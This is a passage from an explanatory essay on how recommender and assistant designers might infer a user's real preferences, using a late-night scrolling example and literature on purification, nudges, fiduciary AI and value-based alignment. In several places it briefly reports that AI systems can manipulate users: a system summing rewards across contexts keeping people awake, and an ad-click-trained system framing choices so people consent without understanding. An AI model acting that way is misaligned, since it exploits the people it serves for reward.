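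The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, who had criticised his defence of purification. In a further reply, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), they acknowledged that he did not fully endorse the approach they were attacking. Hausman treats preferences as evidence of what is good for people, and doesn't think that satisfying them is itself what makes a life go well. He considers the evidence poor when inattention, short-sightedness or addiction has distorted it. A designer who agreed with him would only have to decide how far to trust Ruth's midnight clicks as evidence of what is good for her, without needing to find an inner Ruth.

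*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification differently, by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons. Suppose Ruth intends to do well at work, believes that she needs eight hours' sleep to do so, and prefers watching clips to sleeping. These attitudes clash, and we can see that without imagining a perfect reasoner inside her. But she could remove the clash by giving up either her preference for clips or her ambition, and consistency alone doesn't favour either.

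Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest use of the same calculations, which they call regularisation. A doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent survey answers to go on. The doctor can fit a consistent model to those answers and use it to decide, without claiming to have discovered what the patient really wanted. Developers could likewise treat a reward model as a simplification they need for training. It would then be harder for them to justify overriding Ruth's choice by claiming that the model shows her true preference.

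### When the considered judgement is wrong

So far, the case for listening to Ruth at breakfast has assumed that she judges better then. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly challenged this assumption in *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000). She described Emily, who firmly believes she should finish a doctorate in chemistry but becomes restless and unhappy. Emily feels this way because of facts about her and the course that are good reasons for her to leave, though she doesn't recognise them as reasons. When she quits, she thinks she is being irrational. Arpaly argued that Emily acts more rationally by leaving than she would by staying, because her feelings reflected reasons that she had left out of her judgement.

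Ruth's scrolling could be like this. Suppose she has just moved to a new town, and her colleagues talk about celebrity feuds at lunch. At breakfast she calls the clips a waste of time, but they may be helping her make friends. A designer could check whether she watches less once she has other things to talk about. If she does, her scrolling may have been responding to a good reason. If she watches just as much after everyone at work has lost interest, impulse or habit is more likely.

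Arpaly's argument shows only that a conflict between judgement and action doesn't prove the action wrong. She didn't claim that people usually do better by ignoring their considered judgement. Someone who really is giving in to temptation can also invent a good reason afterwards, so Ruth's own account of lunch would be weaker evidence than a change in her behaviour.

People may also state ideals that they didn't reach by reflection. Ruth might ask for history documentaries because she wants to seem educated, or because her parents taught her that celebrity gossip was for stupid people. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that oppressive social norms can shape people's preferences against their own interests. An ideal that Ruth learned from her parents can still be hers, since people learn most of their values from others. There would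 be more reason to doubt that it was hers if she dropped it once she no longer feared anyone's disapproval.

Asking about a subject can also inflate its importance. Infante and colleagues cite research by Schkade and Kahneman, who found that people's judgements of their satisfaction with life depend on what they are paying attention to at the time. If a designer surveys Ruth about last night's scrolling, she may give it more weight than she would when thinking about her week as a whole. The designer could check for this by first asking how her week went and seeing whether she mentions the scrolling.

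### Overriding a choice or helping someone bind herself

A service that stopped playing clips at eleven because it guessed Ruth would be grateful at breakfast could be accused of paternalism, since it would be restricting an adult for her own good. Sunstein and Thaler, who popularised "nudges" that steer people without removing options, reply that some influence is unavoidable. In their example, which Infante and colleagues discuss, a cafeteria director knows that customers tend to take whatever is most prominent. She has to put something at the front, so Sunstein and Thaler advise her to choose what will make customers better off "as judged by themselves".

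A feed likewise has to put something at the top. But if a customer has no settled preference between cake and fruit, as Infante and colleagues argue, the director must be using her own judgement rather than his. They compare this with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent is openly paternalistic and doesn't pretend that the child's wish is a mistake. A service that quietly moved the feuds down Ruth's feed would be harder to challenge than a parent, because she wouldn't know it had happened.

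Infante and colleagues also discuss Hausman and Welch's distinction between rationally persuading people and using flaws in their decision-making to steer them. Telling Ruth that it is midnight and that she planned to be asleep gives her a reason she can accept or reject. Making the next clip slow to load may be more effective, but it works whether or not she agrees.

Doctors and lawyers already act on their judgement of other people's interests. The law imposes duties of loyalty and care on them because clients depend on them and can't write a contract that covers every situation. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) proposes a procedure for designing AI systems whose operators have the same kind of legal duty. A designer would identify the people to whom the system owes these duties, assess their best interests, and make the system loyal to those interests.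 Loyalty would forbid a service from keeping Ruth awake to sell advertising. It wouldn't settle whether sleeping or watching more clips is in her interests, so the designer would still have to make a judgement that she might dispute.

Sugden would rather not make that judgement. Collins explains in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage* that Sugden wants to base economics on contractarianism, in which policies have to be acceptable to each person, instead of on a planner's view of total welfare. Infante and colleagues add that people who know their choices depend on context may still want others to respect those choices. Thoma (2020) calls the critique of purification powerful and asks how economists can remain anti-paternalist when people's choices are inconsistent. Respecting every choice doesn't settle Ruth's case, because she asked the service at nine to stop at eleven and at midnight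 to carry on, and it can't do both.

Self-binding offers a partial answer. At nine, Ruth sets a lock that closes the app at eleven, so the service enforces her own decision and doesn't have to infer what she wants. Someone who likes scrolling at midnight can leave the lock off. Most participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment used such limits when they were easy to set.

The lock still lets Ruth at nine o'clock overrule Ruth at midnight, who may know something new, such as that her sister has finally replied through the app. If the lock opened after a short wait, she could still read the message, but a passing impulse would have time to fade. A lock that expired after a week would protect her from a bad decision at nine and also produce better evidence. If she renewed it every week for three months, she would be endorsing it after experiencing the results, including any evenings she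 had missed out on.

But self-binding does nothing for people who don't expect to be tempted. A service could reach more of them by turning the lock on by default, but that would be a nudge again. Consent can also be unreliable. Benthall and Shekman warn that a system trained to maximise ad clicks can learn to present choices so that people agree without understanding. A service paid by the hour might learn to ask Ruth about the lock at midnight, when she is most likely to refuse.

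### Values in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI researchers rely too much on preferences, which only rank one option above another and leave out the reasons. They propose modelling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those evaluations against each other where she can, and then acts. At both midnight and breakfast, Ruth may think that the clips are funny and that they make her lose sleep, but weigh the two differently each time. The conflict would then come from how she weighs her evaluations, and the service could learn something stable by finding out what she cares about.

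They also suggest assuming that people use their limited time and mental effort sensibly, and giving more weight to decisions that follow longer thought. They hope this assumption will rule out the absurd explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann showed can fit any behaviour. Their proof shows that some outside assumption is needed, and this one is reasonable in many cases. But it would give Emily's long-held belief in her doctorate more weight than the unhappiness that made her leave, so Arpaly's argument applies to it.

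One compromise is to learn separate rewards for Ruth at midnight and Ruth in the daytime, and to use whichever fits the hour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system that adds up rewards across contexts has an incentive to keep people in the contexts where rewards are highest. If an hour of clips scores 9 points at midnight and an hour of documentaries scores 6 in the afternoon, the system can raise its total by getting Ruth to stay up.

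They would instead train a general assistant to meet standards for a good assistant negotiated by the people affected. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what Ruth wants, help her make an informed choice when her options are hard to compare, and let her values change without manipulating them. They argue that RLHF already works partly this way, because developers ask raters whether an answer is helpful or truthful rather than whether they would enjoy it themselves.

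Negotiated standards would change the question for raters from "Which would you rather watch?" to "How should a good assistant treat someone who planned to be asleep by now?" Raters might well agree that the assistant should remind Ruth of her plan, but they might disagree about whether it should then play the clip. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant should respect a person's autonomy, and also that the person's values can take priority over their immediate requests. These principles may conflict in Ruth's case. Negotiated standards would open the assistant's conduct to public argument, but the majority's idea of a good assistant might not suit her.

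Edelman (2021) is similarly dissatisfied with engagement. In a draft he later replaced with *Making Values Concrete*, he rejects the choice between trusting whatever people click and imposing better values on them. He thinks people know best about their own lives, but that their engagement doesn't settle what they value. He distinguishes people's visions for society from what he calls "meaning nuggets", and believes designers can collect the nuggets as reliably as revealed preferences.

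Values might help in a case like the film Ruth watched on mending a tap. Her engagement record would show one click on a plumbing video. If the service asked why she was glad to have watched it, she might say that she liked being able to look after her own home. The service could then offer a film about rewiring a lamp, which neither her clicks nor her requests would have suggested. People can state values for show too, so a designer would need to check whether she finds the recommended films meaningful after watching them.

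### What to record about Ruth

These positions would lead a designer to collect different information.

| View | What the designer would record |
|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Which desire Ruth wants to act on, and whether she is still divided about it |
| Railton | What she decides after seeing how earlier late nights turned out |
| Gul and Pesendorfer | Whether she chooses fewer options in advance, such as by setting a lock |
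| Bernheim and Rangel | Each choice with the conditions in which she made it, and separate evidence of impairment |
| Infante and colleagues | Her choices in each context, without treating any combined score as her true preference |
| Arpaly | Whether she scrolls less when a good reason for scrolling disappears |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Her reasons and values, and people's judgements of how a good assistant should treat her |
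| Edelman | What she found meaningful, and why |

Whichever of these views its designer holds, a service has good grounds to close the app at eleven if Ruth sets the lock every week, still wants it after seeing her own ratings, and says she is not divided about it. If she only complains at breakfast and never uses the lock, the records may conflict, and a service could reasonably remind her of the time and leave the choice to her.

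Most of this information is more personal than a click. A service with records of when Ruth is tired, what she is ashamed of and which reasons persuade her could help her get to bed, but it could also use them to keep her scrolling. The duty of loyalty that Benthall and Shekman describe would therefore matter even more for such a service than for one that only counts clicks.
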